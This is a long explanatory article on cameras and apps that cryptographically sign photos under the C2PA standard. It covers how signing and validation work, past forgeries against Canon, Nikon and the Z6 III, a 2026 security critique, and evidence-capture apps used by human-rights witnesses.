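# Cameras and phones that sign what they record, as proof that a recording is genuine

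## How a camera signs a recording and how the signature is checked

A signing camera is a camera or phone that attaches a cryptographic signature to a picture when taking it. Anyone who receives the file can use the signature to check what kind of device took the picture and whether the file has changed since. The first consumer camera to do this under an open industry standard was Leica's M11-P of October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), and phones have followed.

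Signed recordings could be used as evidence. Suppose an international agreement forbids AI training runs above a certain size (a training run is the long computation, on many thousands of chips, that produces an AI model). An employee of an AI company gives the body that monitors the agreement a photograph of a control-room monitor that, the employee says, shows a forbidden run. The company calls the photograph a fake. It could well be one, since generative AI systems can now produce photorealistic images at scale, as the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) notes in *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026). The monitoring body can't settle the matter by looking at the picture, but if the camera had signed it, the body could at least check the signature mathematically.

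### Hashes, keys and certificates

A hash function is a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, one of the three hash functions that C2PA allows, always gives 256 bits, or 64 hexadecimal digits. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash, so a hash can be used to identify a file. A hash alone is little proof that a photograph is genuine, because anyone who alters the photograph can compute a new hash and send that instead.

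The device generates a pair of numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it can give to anyone. It uses the private key to compute a digital signature from a hash of the recording. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature and the hash belong together, but not to make a new signature.

In ECDSA, one of the schemes that C2PA allows, the private key is a whole number $d$ and the public key is a point $Q = dG$ on an elliptic curve, where $G$ is a fixed, published point. Computing $Q$ from $d$ is fast, but nobody knows a feasible way to compute $d$ from $Q$. To sign a hash $z$, the device picks a fresh random number $k$, takes $r$ from the horizontal coordinate of the point $kG$, and computes $s = k^{-1}(z + rd)$, with all the arithmetic modulo a fixed large prime. The signature is the pair $(r, s)$. The checker computes $s^{-1}zG + s^{-1}rQ$, which equals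 $kG$ if the hash, signature and public key match, and compares its horizontal coordinate with $r$. A different hash gives a different point.

A forger can generate a key pair too, so anyone checking a signature needs to know whose public key they have. A certificate is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a given public key belongs to a given device, app or organisation. The authority has its own certificate, perhaps from a higher authority, and the chain ends at a root certificate that the checking software already holds. Web browsers verify a bank's site in the same way, with certificates in the same format (X.509). If a key leaks, the authority can revoke the certificate, although revocation can fail, as the Canon and Nikon cases show.

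A signature is trustworthy only if the private key stays secret. Better devices generate the key inside a secure element, a tamper-resistant chip that computes signatures on request and does not let anyone read the key. A forger then has to get hold of a device and make it sign something other than a genuine recording. Attestation makes this harder. As C2PA describes it, a key in the hardware signs data from the app together with measurements of the app and the platform it runs on, so a modified app can be detected.

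The owner of a camera can usually set its clock, so the camera's own time is weak evidence of when a recording was made. A trusted timestamp comes from an outside time-stamping authority, which receives a hash, adds the time from its own clock and signs the two together. This proves that the hashed data existed by that time, but not how long it had existed before then.

### What C2PA puts into a file

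Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, according to C2PA's chronology. C2PA publishes an open standard for signed records of a media file's origin and edits, which it calls Content Credentials in public. Version 1.0 came out in December 2021. In February 2026, C2PA described version 2.3, from December 2025, as the latest.

The smallest unit in C2PA's specification, *Content Credentials*, is the assertion, a labelled statement about the file, such as the camera's make, a thumbnail, or the actions performed on the picture. C2PA (2025), in *C2PA Content Credentials Explained*, counts 20 standard kinds, two of which are compulsory. One is the actions assertion, where, as C2PA explains for implementers, the device or program must state whether it created the file or opened an existing one for editing. For new content, it must also give a source type, which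 distinguishes a camera capture from AI model output. The other is the hard binding, a hash that ties the record to the exact bytes of one file.

The claim lists these assertions, with a hash of each. It also names the claim generator, meaning the hardware or software that put the claim together, and sorts the assertions into "created" and "gathered" ones. The signer is responsible only for the created ones. A GPS position in a photograph's ordinary metadata may well be covered by the hard binding, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed, but C2PA still does not hold the signer responsible for its accuracy. If the camera copies the position into a created assertion, the signer is asserting it, which makes a large difference to anyone trying to place a photograph inside a particular building.

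The device then signs the claim. The claim contains the hashes of the assertions, and the hard binding contains the hash of the picture, so one signature covers both the assertions and the picture. The assertions, claim and claim signature make up the manifest, which is usually stored inside the picture file. The signer is a device or a program. C2PA removed people and organisations from the core trust model in version 2.0 (January 2024), so a standard manifest does not identify who took the picture unless someone adds an optional identity statement.

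If the device has a network connection, it should also send a hash of the new signature to a time-stamping authority and store the reply. A phone that has no connection, as may happen inside a guarded building, can record only the time on its own clock, which C2PA treats as an untrusted claim. Somebody can add a trusted timestamp later if the signing certificate has not yet expired, but it proves only that the picture existed by the time the phone was back online. Without a trusted timestamp, the manifest stops being valid when the certificate expires.

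Editing software that supports the standard keeps the old manifest and adds a new one, which lists the earlier version of the picture as an "ingredient". After several edits the file carries a chain of manifests. Only the hard binding in the last one, called the active manifest, can be used to check the present file, because the exact bytes that the earlier bindings cover are gone. The editing program therefore has to validate each ingredient when importing it and record the results in the new manifest. Anyone who receives an edited photograph relies on that program for the link between what the camera signed and the edited picture.

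An editor may also redact assertions from an earlier manifest, for instance to remove a location. The new claim must list the redacted assertions, and C2PA forbids redacting the actions or the hard binding.

### What the checking software reports

A validator, the program that checks a manifest, returns a list of status codes. The specification defines dozens of them, many for malformed records or special file types. For an ordinary signed photograph four pairs matter most:

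| Check | What the validator computes | Success code | Failure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature intact | Tests the signature on the claim with the public key from the certificate | `claimSignature.validated` | `claimSignature.mismatch` |
| Assertions unchanged | Hashes each assertion and compares it with the list in the claim | `assertion.hashedURI.match` | `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch` |
| File unchanged | Hashes the file and compares the result with the hard binding | `assertion.dataHash.match` | `assertion.dataHash.mismatch` |
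| Signer recognised | Follows the certificate chain up to a root on a trust list | `signingCredential.trusted` | `signingCredential.untrusted` |

The trust list check in the last row matters because a forger can make a key pair and a certificate at home and sign a generated picture with them. The signature would be intact and the file unchanged, so only the trust list check would fail. C2PA therefore distinguishes Valid manifests from Trusted ones, which are a subset of the Valid ones.

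The C2PA Trust List contains certificate authorities that issue certificates to signing hardware and software, and C2PA keeps a separate list for time-stamping authorities. Validators may add their own roots. C2PA's *Security Considerations* describes a validator that holds only the roots for a limited set of sources, which would suit an inspectorate that issues its own cameras and only needs to check recordings from them.

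"File unchanged" also needs a qualification, because the hard binding can leave parts of the file out of the hash. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), a critique of the standard, calls the result "weak file integrity" because a validator need not detect changes in the excluded parts, and argues that it should detect a change to any bit, including ordinary metadata. The criticism is fair, though validators do have a code for exclusions beyond the manifest itself (`assertion.dataHash.additionalExclusionsPresent`). C2PA classes that code as informational, not as a failure, so a careful reader can see the gap but someone who looks only for a green tick won't.

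The same critique says that C2PA was not designed to determine authenticity and that some of its advocates have talked as if it were. The specification's glossary adds to the confusion by defining "authenticity" as a set of facts that software can verify as free from tampering, which is much narrower than what most people mean by the word. C2PA agrees about the standard's limits, stating that Content Credentials make no judgment on whether provenance information is "true", only on whether it is well-formed, untampered and from a recognised signer.

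### The conformance programme and its two levels

A trust list is reliable only if the products behind its certificates are reliable, so C2PA runs a conformance programme for signing software, validating software and certificate authorities. Makers sign a legal agreement and submit evidence, and C2PA adds the products it accepts to a public list.

Products that sign also get an assurance level. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, from the Adobe project out of which C2PA partly grew, explains the level as a degree of confidence that the claims a product signs reflect its intended behaviour. C2PA has defined two levels so far, and Level 2 is the higher. To obtain either, a maker has to document its product's security architecture, including how the product generates and stores keys and how it resists misconfiguration, abuse and exploitation. The requirements extend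 to:

- the picture and the assertions, both while the device generates them and while it passes them along internally
- the environment in which the signing software runs
- the signing key

The requirements specify properties and let makers choose the method. Level 1 gives makers more freedom, while for Level 2 they will probably need dedicated hardware for their keys. Two Level 2 phones may still protect their keys in different ways.

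The certificate authority writes the level into the signing certificate, where any validator can read it. It first checks static evidence (the product's design) and dynamic evidence (the state of the product's security at the time of issue). The design sets a maximum level for the product, but an individual device can receive a certificate below that maximum, presumably when something about its current state falls short. Anyone assessing a leaked photograph should therefore go by the level in that file's certificate, since the level in the maker's press release is only the product's maximum.

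### One photograph, from shutter to check

Suppose the employee photographs the monitor with a conforming phone, and the finished JPEG is 4,000,000 bytes. The manifest has to go into the file ahead of the image data, but it must also contain a hash of that same file. C2PA solves this circular problem by leaving the manifest's own bytes out of the hash. The phone does the following, where the numbers are invented but plausible.

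1. It reserves 50,000 bytes for the manifest, starting at byte 1,000. It runs SHA-256 over everything else, which means bytes 0 to 999 and 51,000 to 3,999,999, and obtains a hash $h$.
2. It writes the hard binding, containing $h$ and the position of the excluded range, and the other assertions: a camera created this file, the phone is of such a model, here is a thumbnail.
3. It hashes each assertion and lists the hashes in the claim.
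4. It hashes the claim and passes the result to the secure element, which returns a signature.
5. If it has a connection, it obtains a trusted timestamp for the signature.
6. It writes the whole manifest into the reserved gap and pads out the remainder.

(For JPEGs the specification actually prefers to hash the file's named segments separately. One long range is easier to follow, and the logic is the same.)

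The monitoring body's validator takes the certificate out of the manifest and uses its public key to check the signature on the claim. It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the hash in the claim, then hashes the 3,950,000 bytes outside the gap and compares the result with $h$. Finally, it traces the certificate to the trust list and checks the timestamp and any revocation information. If every check passes, a device with a recognised certificate signed exactly this picture, no later than the time in the timestamp.

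If someone changes one pixel with ordinary software and puts the old manifest back, the validator computes a new hash $h'$, which matches $h$ in only about half of its 256 bits, and reports `assertion.dataHash.mismatch`. The signature is still valid because the claim hasn't changed. The forger can write $h'$ into the hard binding, but then the hash of that assertion no longer matches the one in the claim. Correcting the claim invalidates the signature, and the forger needs the private key in the secure element to make a new one under the phone's certificate.

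The validator cannot measure how much a picture has changed. A messaging app that recompresses the picture produces the same mismatch as a forger who adds a rack of servers to it.

Deleting the whole manifest is much easier than any of this, and it produces no mismatch. The validator has nothing to check and cannot tell the picture from one that was never signed. C2PA acknowledges that it offers no protection against complete removal, although a soft binding (a watermark or an image fingerprint) can sometimes lead back to a stored copy of the manifest. A missing manifest is therefore not evidence of forgery. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), a review of evidence for visual media, rightly treats the origin of such a picture as unresolved. Without a manifest, there would be no signature check to counter the company's claim that the employee's photograph is fake.

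### Where in the device the signing happens

The security of a signed picture depends heavily on which part of the phone signs it. A picture passes through several components before it is saved as a file, and an attacker who can alter or replace it before the signing step can have a false picture signed by a genuine key.

Signing happens latest when an app does it, because the app signs whatever picture the operating system gives it. If somebody controls the operating system or has altered the app, the picture may not have come from the lens. Attestation and a key in hardware make this kind of forgery much harder, because they let the app prove that it is genuine and running on an unmodified system, but the app still depends on a large amount of software.

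The camera's main processor can sign earlier, either in the camera's built-in software or in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the ordinary operating system cannot read or alter. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes a capture pipeline of this kind that also adds an attestation to the manifest as proof that specific certified firmware did the signing. An outside checker then has much less to trust, but must still trust the certified firmware and the maker of the chip. The paper therefore goes slightly too far in arguing that the checker does not need to trust the device's software.

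The processor signs whatever data reaches it. C2PA gives the example of an attacker who injects data between the lens and the processor, so that the camera signs a fake. Signing inside the image sensor prevents this attack, because the data is signed before it leaves the chip. But turning raw sensor data into a viewable photograph means developing and compressing it, which changes the data, so the device needs further proof that the finished picture came from what the sensor signed.

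Signing a recording closer to the image sensor does not prove that the scene in front of the lens was real. C2PA's threat model includes someone photographing a high-definition television. The camera correctly records and signs the image on the screen, and a viewer mistakes it for a photograph of the real event.

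## Canon and Nikon cameras that could be made to authenticate false pictures

Camera makers sold systems for verifying pictures long before C2PA existed. Canon released its first verification kit in 2002, alongside the EOS-1Ds, and Nikon built a similar feature into its higher-end digital cameras. Both companies were targeting police forces, insurers and news agencies. In 2010 and 2011 ElcomSoft, a Moscow company that makes forensic software, broke both systems by extracting the secret keys from the cameras.

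### Canon's shared secret

Canon's cameras added a block of authentication data, which Canon called Original Decision Data, to each picture. To check a picture, the customer needed a Canon kit that cost about $700 and included a smart card and Windows software. The Associated Press was among the users, according to ElcomSoft's *Canon Original Data Security System Compromised* (2010).

The ElcomSoft researcher Dmitry Sklyarov worked out what the block contained. As Sklyarov (2011), in *Forging Canon Original Decision Data*, describes version 2 of the system, the camera divides the picture file into four regions and computes a hash of each, $h_0$ to $h_3$. It then computes an authentication code for the whole file:

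$$c = \mathrm{HMAC}_K(h_0 \,\|\, h_1 \,\|\, h_2 \,\|\, h_3)$$

HMAC is a calculation that mixes data with a secret key $K$, which is 256 bits long here. The bars mean that the four hashes are placed end to end. Each region also gets its own code.

Canon's system has no public key, so the code isn't a digital signature in the sense of the previous section, although ElcomSoft's press release calls it one. Checking the code requires computing it again with the same secret $K$, and anyone who can do that can also make a valid code for a false picture. Canon therefore had to hide the secret in the checking kit as well as in every camera.

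Canon also used the same key for every camera of a given model, except for the last 32 bits, which the camera replaced with its own body number. Anyone can read that number in the picture's metadata, so a forger who extracted the key from one EOS 30D could authenticate a picture as coming from any EOS 30D.

Version 3, which Canon introduced in 2007, gave every camera its own secret. The camera derived its HMAC key from this secret, the body number and another value stored in the file. Sklyarov found that someone who knew one camera's secret and identifying numbers could still forge the data for any camera. His slides don't explain why, but the most likely reason is that Canon's kit never checked whether the secret and the body number belonged to the same camera. Version 3 also had a smaller flaw. Some cameras derived their supposedly random values from the number of shots taken so far, so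 a stranger could work out that number from a single picture.

Canon had stored the keys in the camera's memory in a disguised form, and Sklyarov could copy that memory and run his own programs on the camera's processor. GCVE, a public database of security flaws, lists ten models from which he extracted keys and describes the problem as a design flaw that cannot be fixed. Another researcher, Laurent Clévy, also worked out Canon's scheme and wrote a program that recomputes the codes, according to *Digic8 Oracle*, a hack.lu conference abstract. ElcomSoft published forgeries that anyone with Canon's kit could test. Computerworld reported that one of them, which showed an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the moon, passed the kit's tampering check.

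ElcomSoft's chief executive called the whole system useless. Sklyarov was a little more careful in his slides, conceding that he could not yet forge version 2 data for models whose key he had not extracted. This limit offered little reassurance because he already had many keys.

Sklyarov reported the flaw to Canon and to CERT, a centre that coordinates the repair of security flaws, on 21 September 2010. Canon still hadn't replied when he spoke at a conference in Heidelberg six months later. He thought Canon could do nothing for the cameras it had already sold. For future models, he recommended computing the code inside a separate chip that never reveals the key, and preventing the camera from running programs that aren't Canon's. Phones that sign recordings today use much the same design, with a secure element for the key and attestation for the software.

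### Nikon's private key

Nikon used real digital signatures. ElcomSoft's chief executive, Katalov, wrote in the blog post *Nikon Image Authentication System* (2011) that the camera hashed the image data and the metadata separately and signed each hash with a 1,024-bit RSA private key. Nikon's design was better than Canon's because its checking software needed only the public key, so taking that software apart would not have helped a forger.

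The private key was still in the camera, though, and ElcomSoft extracted it. Katalov writes that this one key discredited the signatures of all nine current models with the feature, from the D200 to the D3X. That only makes sense if the models shared a key, or if Nikon's software accepted the same key for all of them.

ElcomSoft (2011) withheld the details of the extraction, so outsiders could not repeat it from the announcement. They could, however, download a set of forged pictures and check them with Nikon's own software. ElcomSoft sells forensic tools and stood to gain from publicity, so the forgeries are much better evidence than the company's claims.

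Nikon answered ElcomSoft's warning with a standard reply referring the company to its local dealer. Katalov argued that to repair the system, Nikon would have to redesign how its cameras stored the key, generate a new key, and revoke the old one by updating the checking software. He expected Nikon to do none of this. Revoking the old key would also have seriously harmed Nikon's customers, because the software would then have rejected every genuine picture the affected cameras had signed.

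A hash chain set up before a key is stolen can limit the damage from the theft. In *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked*, Schneier (2011) recalled co-authoring a paper fifteen years earlier that proposed this approach. Each record in the chain includes a hash of the one before it. If someone else holds a copy of the chain, a thief who later gets the key cannot insert a picture into the earlier sequence without breaking the links.

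### The Nikon Z6 III in 2025

Nikon tried again in 2025, this time with the C2PA standard. On 27 August it released firmware 2.00, an update to the built-in software of its Z6 III mirrorless camera. The Z6 III thus became the first Nikon product to support the Nikon Authenticity Service, which Nikon aimed mainly at media organisations and at creators who need a high level of trust. According to the camera's manual, the owner connects the camera to Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service, and imports a certificate. Nikon could now withdraw certificates from cameras, which its 2011 system was not built to do.

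About a week later, a photographer named Adam Horshack reported a way round it, which PetaPixel describes in *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability*. The camera's multiple-exposure function blends several pictures into one, and one of them can be a file already on the memory card. The camera did not check whether that file carried a signature or which camera had made it, and it signed the blended picture like any other photograph.

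Horshack owned two Z6 IIIs and had enabled signing on only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!". The signing camera then combined this picture with a completely black frame of its own and signed the blend. The Content Authenticity Initiative's online checking tool accepted it as a photograph from a Z6 III, although the signing camera had contributed nothing visible.

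The signature matched the file, and Horshack had not extracted the private key or tampered with the cryptography, but the signature falsely implied that the signing camera had recorded the scene. A C2PA manifest can disclose the use of an earlier file by listing it as an ingredient. PetaPixel proposed that the camera refuse unsigned files in a multiple exposure, and Horshack suggested that it not sign multiple exposures at all. Horshack's remedy is safer and would inconvenience photographers very little.

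Nikon called the feature a beta version, but it was open to the public. The company confirmed the problem on 4 September and had suspended the service by 5 September. It did not specify the problem in its short suspension notice, which Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025) reproduces. PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) described the multiple-exposure flaw as almost certainly the reason.

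In the first demonstration, the picture on the memory card was still a photograph of a graphic, so Horshack had achieved little more than recapture, which means pointing a genuine signing camera at a screen or print. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* reports that in a second demonstration, later in September, he used AI to generate an image of a pug flying an airliner and converted it into Nikon's own raw format, so that the camera treated it as one of its own files. The camera signed an exact digital copy of the generated image, which had none of the reflections or distortions that can reveal a photograph of a screen to an analyst.

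Nikon then wrote to the service's registered users to say that it would invalidate every certificate issued between the launch and the suspension, and that the credentials on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. This applied to genuine photographs as well as false ones. Presumably Nikon had no choice, since the flaw had been there from the first day and a signed file gave no reliable sign of whether its owner had exploited it.

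The sources give different dates for the revocation. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, the critique of C2PA from April 2026, puts it in November 2025. But a PetaPixel article describes Nikon's email and reports that Horshack's pictures already failed when he forced a revocation check. That article dates the discovery of the flaw to "earlier this month", which means September. The critique also says that more than six months had passed since the revocation, which fits September better than November.

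*Content Inauthentication*, an article on Thom Hogan's site for Nikon users, Z System User, said a fix would come "probably soon". Nearly a year later, on 25 August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* described the service as still disabled.

### Why revocation did not settle the matter

The suspension only stopped new certificates from reaching cameras. According to PetaPixel, a Z6 III that already had one could go on signing until its owner synchronised it with Nikon Imaging Cloud, which removed the certificate. Anyone who wanted to make forgeries could keep the certificate by keeping the camera offline.

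Anyone who checks a picture signed with a revoked certificate is supposed to learn that the certificate is no longer good. But in September 2025 the available tools did not check for revocation by default. C2PA's open-source software kit could do the check if a user switched it on. When Horshack did so, his false pictures failed validation. He filed a request asking that c2patool, a widely used checking program, look for revoked certificates by default. He also said that Nikon had done everything it could, which seems fair as far as the revocation goes, since Nikon does not control other people's checking software.

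By April 2026 the main tools still did not dependably check for revoked certificates. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* tested an AI image that Horshack's camera had signed. Adobe's Inspect tool reported the signature as valid. Another validator, Verifieddit, correctly reported it as invalid but did not mention the revocation. Both tools count as conforming under C2PA's rules. A journalist who opened the picture in Adobe's tool would have learned that a Nikon camera had signed it, but not that Nikon had revoked the certificate months before.

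For privacy reasons, C2PA's rules make it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked. A validator that does check may use only the Online Certificate Status Protocol, in which it queries an online service about one certificate at a time. Each query can reveal to the service's operator that somebody is examining a picture signed under that certificate. This is a concern for an organization that has secretly received a photograph from an employee, because the query alone might reveal that there has been a leak.

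The researchers reply that C2PA chose the wrong remedy. A certificate revocation list contains all of an authority's revoked certificates, so a validator can download the list and check a certificate without revealing which one. The criticism is convincing because C2PA forbids validators to use this more private method, yet cites privacy as the reason for making the check optional.

A monitoring body could avoid much of this problem by running its own validator with the revocation check switched on. But it couldn't make newspapers or the accused company do the same, so in a public dispute each side might well be able to cite a result from a conforming tool that supports its position.

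### The April 2026 analysis of the standard

The Nikon case is only one of the examples in the critique, which comes from researchers at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, the US National Security Agency and Hacker Factor, the firm of the forensic analyst Neal Krawetz. They describe it as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. They examined version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and version 0.1 of the conformance programme, and they say that the weaknesses persist up to version 2.4.

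The analysis measures C2PA against five goals. C2PA claims only the first two, and the researchers argue that any such system also needs the other three.

| Goal | What it requires | Claimed by C2PA? | Main evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity | Validators detect tampering with the credentials | Yes | Validators accept signatures under revoked certificates |
| Weak file integrity | Validators detect changes to the file outside the excluded parts | Yes | The same |
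| Timestamp agreement | The signing device and the validator agree on the timestamp | No | A replaced timestamp goes unnoticed |
| Validator consistency | Validators with the same version and trust lists reach the same verdict | No | Adobe's tool and Verifieddit disagree about the Nikon image |
| Strong file integrity | Validators detect a change to any bit of the file | No | A changed GPS position goes unnoticed |

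*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* concludes that C2PA meets none of the five. For the first two, it argues that someone with a compromised key can sign anything, and that validators which don't check for revocation will accept it. The researchers did not break the hashes or the signature schemes, which they call battle tested. If nobody has compromised the key, changing a pixel still produces the mismatch described in the previous section. C2PA therefore does the two things it claims to do as long as every certificate is trustworthy, but it has no dependable way to tell users when one no longer is, as happened with the Z6 III.

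#### Timestamps

An attacker can change an image's timestamp without a compromised key. The trusted timestamp covers the camera's signature, but nothing that the camera signs refers to the timestamp, so anyone who has the file can replace the timestamp with another. The researchers found this gap with formal methods, describing the protocol mathematically and analysing what an attacker could do. They then changed the timestamp on a real image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify tool displayed the new date without warning that it might not be the original.

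An honest time-stamping authority certifies only the present time, so an attacker who replaces a picture's timestamp can make the picture look newer but not older. But suppose an employee's photograph of a room carries a timestamp from March, and the company says it built the room in May. If someone swaps the timestamp for one from June, the file no longer proves that the company is lying. A later date might also make it look as if the camera signed the picture after its certificate had been revoked. The employee can guard against this by keeping an untouched copy or by giving one to the monitoring body at once.

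Many cameras don't supply a trusted timestamp. Camera Bits, which makes software for press photographers, says that timestamps are missing from most cameras that sign under C2PA, according to PetaPixel's *Photo Mechanic to Support C2PA, Giving Photographers Proof of Authorship* (2026). In May 2026, Canon began to roll out a system for news organisations that can add timestamps from a trusted authority to pictures from the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II. But Canon notes that the date and time of capture come from the camera's own clock and may be wrong.

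#### Locations, expiry dates and certification

The researchers tested metadata on Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which stores the GPS position in the part of the file that the hash leaves out. They could therefore change the position in a signed photograph without invalidating the signature. Proofmode Verify, another conforming validator, showed the false location without a warning. C2PA permits such exclusions so that people can remove sensitive information later, but the researchers suggest using additional signatures for this instead. Until that changes, a valid signature may not be evidence that the location shown with it is correct.

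Some credentials also fail on files that nobody has tampered with. An image from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project passed validation in January 2025, but a year later the same file failed in both the Verify tool and Adobe's. The researchers attribute such failures partly to expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A dispute over an international agreement could easily last longer.

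Finally, they criticise the conformance programme. They say that certification relies largely on what makers report about themselves, that nobody examines the product's behaviour or source code, and that the programme sets no security requirements for validators. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*, which introduced the programme, describes it as the product of more than a year of work on security levels and testing protocols. Both accounts could be accurate, since a reviewer can study a maker's documents carefully without trying to break the product. The researchers recommend independent audits, which would help but would not guarantee security. Canon's old system was certified under Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. sec-certs' *Comparing certificates* shows that Canon obtained the certificate in 2007 for the EOS-1D Mark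 III at EAL2, the second-lowest of seven levels. That camera is not among the ten whose keys Sklyarov extracted, but by his account a single secret from any other camera of its generation was enough to forge its data.

#### Responses to the analysis

C2PA does not appear to have published a reply. According to version 2.2 of its *Security Considerations*, the design aims to prevent unauthorised tampering with both the content and the manifest, a claim the researchers dispute. C2PA and Google seem to have accepted part of the criticism. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* reports that version 2.3 and the Pixel 10 Pro adopted some of the researchers' suggestions. Version 2.4, from April 2026, addresses none of the remaining suggestions.

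Krawetz has a stake in the matter, since he has been evaluating C2PA since 2021 and runs an online service for analysing photographs, according to a talk announcement from UMBC (2026). But other people can repeat the tests, as they can with ElcomSoft's forgeries. The software engineer Sean Goedecke takes a more favourable view of C2PA. He thinks it is fairly robust, except against physical attacks on cameras, because the trust list check guards against home-made certificates. He adds that camera hardware is not his field. The Z6 III case doesn't fit either of these categories very well, because Horshack used a function from the manual, without opening up the signing camera or making a certificate.

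### From extracted keys to misused functions

In 2011, a forger needed physical access to a camera only once, to extract its key. Any computer could then use the key to produce unlimited authenticated pictures, and the makers had no practical way to withdraw it. In 2025, a forger had to use a Z6 III with a certificate to make each false picture, and Nikon could revoke that certificate. Nikon also suspended its service about a day after confirming the 2025 flaw, whereas it and Canon had given no useful answer to ElcomSoft's earlier warnings for months.

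In all three cases an outsider found the flaw in cameras that anyone could buy, and the checking tools continued to accept false pictures as genuine. Once the flaw was known, the signatures on genuine pictures no longer proved they were real. Nobody could tell a real Canon photograph from a forged one by its signature alone, and Nikon's revocation in 2025 covered every certificate, regardless of how its owner had used it.

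The protection that Sklyarov recommended in 2011 would not have stopped Horshack. A secure chip protects the key but signs whatever hash the camera's software sends it, and blocking outside programs would not have helped because the multiple-exposure function was Nikon's own. A maker of signing cameras therefore has to examine every function that can put image data into a signed file, including those that import, blend or edit pictures. An ordinary camera has many such functions, most of which could be left out of a device intended for evidence.

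## Capture apps for human-rights witnesses

People who photograph war crimes may be in danger if someone sees them, and those they accuse can call the pictures fake. An employee with a photograph of a forbidden training run would have both problems. In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), Gregory recalls that his organisation WITNESS, which promotes the use of video to defend human rights, and the Guardian Project, a group of software developers, began building capture tools about fifteen years ago. They were responding to many claims that real footage from places such as Syria was fake. Their work led to the app ProofMode. The International Bar Association (IBA) launched a similar app, eyeWitness to Atrocities, in 2015. Starling Lab, a research group at Stanford University, has combined ProofMode with outside records and storage.

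### What the apps record and sign

ProofMode was designed to run in the background and create proof data for every photo and video the phone takes. Guardian Project's *Combating “Fake News” With a Smartphone “Proof Mode”* (2017) lists design goals that include requiring no account and leaving the original file unmodified, with the proof data in a separate file. According to Schneier's *“Proof Mode” for your Smartphone Camera* (2017), each installation generates its own key pair under OpenPGP, a standard for signing and encrypting messages. The app signs each picture, then combines the picture's SHA-256 hash with a snapshot of the phone's sensor data, including GPS position, altitude, Wi-Fi and mobile networks, and hardware type, and signs the result.

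No authority certifies such a key, so the recipient needs another way to find out whose phone signed the file. ProofMode now supports C2PA, and Guardian Project's *Proofmode and C2PA* also lists a service that verifies devices and signs attestations.

eyeWitness, which runs only on Android, has its own camera function. It records the GPS position, date and time, the phone's movement, and nearby cell towers and Wi-Fi networks, according to IJNet's *How eyeWitness to Atrocities empowers journalists to record evidence of international crimes*. As the International Bar Association's *Ukrainian court cases rely on footage captured with the IBA-founded eyeWitness* explains, the app computes a hash at the moment of capture. When the witness uploads the recording, the system computes a new hash and compares the two. A match shows that the file did not change in between, provided nobody tampered with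 the app.

The extra data can be wrong even when nobody is cheating. Betts and Vazquez Llorente, then eyeWitness's director and senior legal adviser, warn in *Making your metadata matter* (2020) that an app without a GPS reading may take the last known position from the phone's memory, which could be miles away. A file might end up with two contradictory positions. To test an app, they suggest taking a photo in a safe place, turning off mobile data and Wi-Fi, taking more photos at widely separated locations, and checking that the coordinates change. Cell-tower data needs more work because it consists of code numbers that an investigator has to look up in a database.

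### Why the signature does not show what the lens saw

ProofMode can sign pictures that the phone running it did not take. In one set of field instructions, Starling Lab tells photojournalists to use an SD card to load pictures from a professional camera onto an Android phone, select them in the gallery, and have ProofMode generate proof. It tells them to do this close to the time and place of capture, presumably because the proof records the phone's location at signing. This was a sensible workaround for photographers whose cameras could not sign, but the procedure would not stop someone from importing an AI-generated picture in the same way.

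eyeWitness avoids this particular weakness by taking the pictures itself, but like any capture app it depends on the phone's operating system. If someone substituted a false picture before the app computed the hash, the hashes at capture and upload would still match perfectly. An eyeWitness representative in Ukraine says in dev.ua's *The eyeWitness to Atrocities app capturing Russian war crimes* that the location data, timestamps and signatures make recordings "impossible to fake", which is too strong. The app's technical team is more cautious and describes regular security audits and work to harden the code against new threats. Google concedes the general point about its own Pixel phones, where any claim depends on the integrity of the app and the operating system.

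Starling Lab has tried to move the signing into hardware. Its *Secure Enclave Signing* describes a 2022 prototype that paired a camera with a phone, whose secure chip signed a hash of each picture. This protects the key, but the phone still has to receive the hash from another device. The lab's *Authenticated Camera Capture* reports that such pairings were awkward in the field because Wi-Fi connections failed and batteries drained. The lab also worked with Canon and Reuters to test a camera that signed the pictures itself.

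A phone's reported location is a separate weakness. Starling Lab's *5G Network Attestation* acknowledges that people who control their own phones can falsify any of the metadata, for example with software that fakes a GPS position. It addresses this by using the mobile network as an independent check. The operator confirms the SIM card's identity and the phone's location, and the phone can send the picture's hash by text message when the connection is too weak for the whole file. A forger would then have to be at the claimed location, or have an accomplice there, but could still submit a false picture from it.

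### Custody by a third party

The makers therefore rely on much more than the app. Betts said in TRIAL International's *The smartphone app capturing the worst atrocities* that documentation is useless if the rest of the chain is not watertight. In *Making your metadata matter part 2* (2020), Betts and Vazquez Llorente ask when the app generated the hash and who could have altered the file or its metadata afterwards. A hash made a day after the photograph was taken cannot rule out edits during that day. A witness who keeps the only copy on a personal drive must also convince the court that nobody altered it there.

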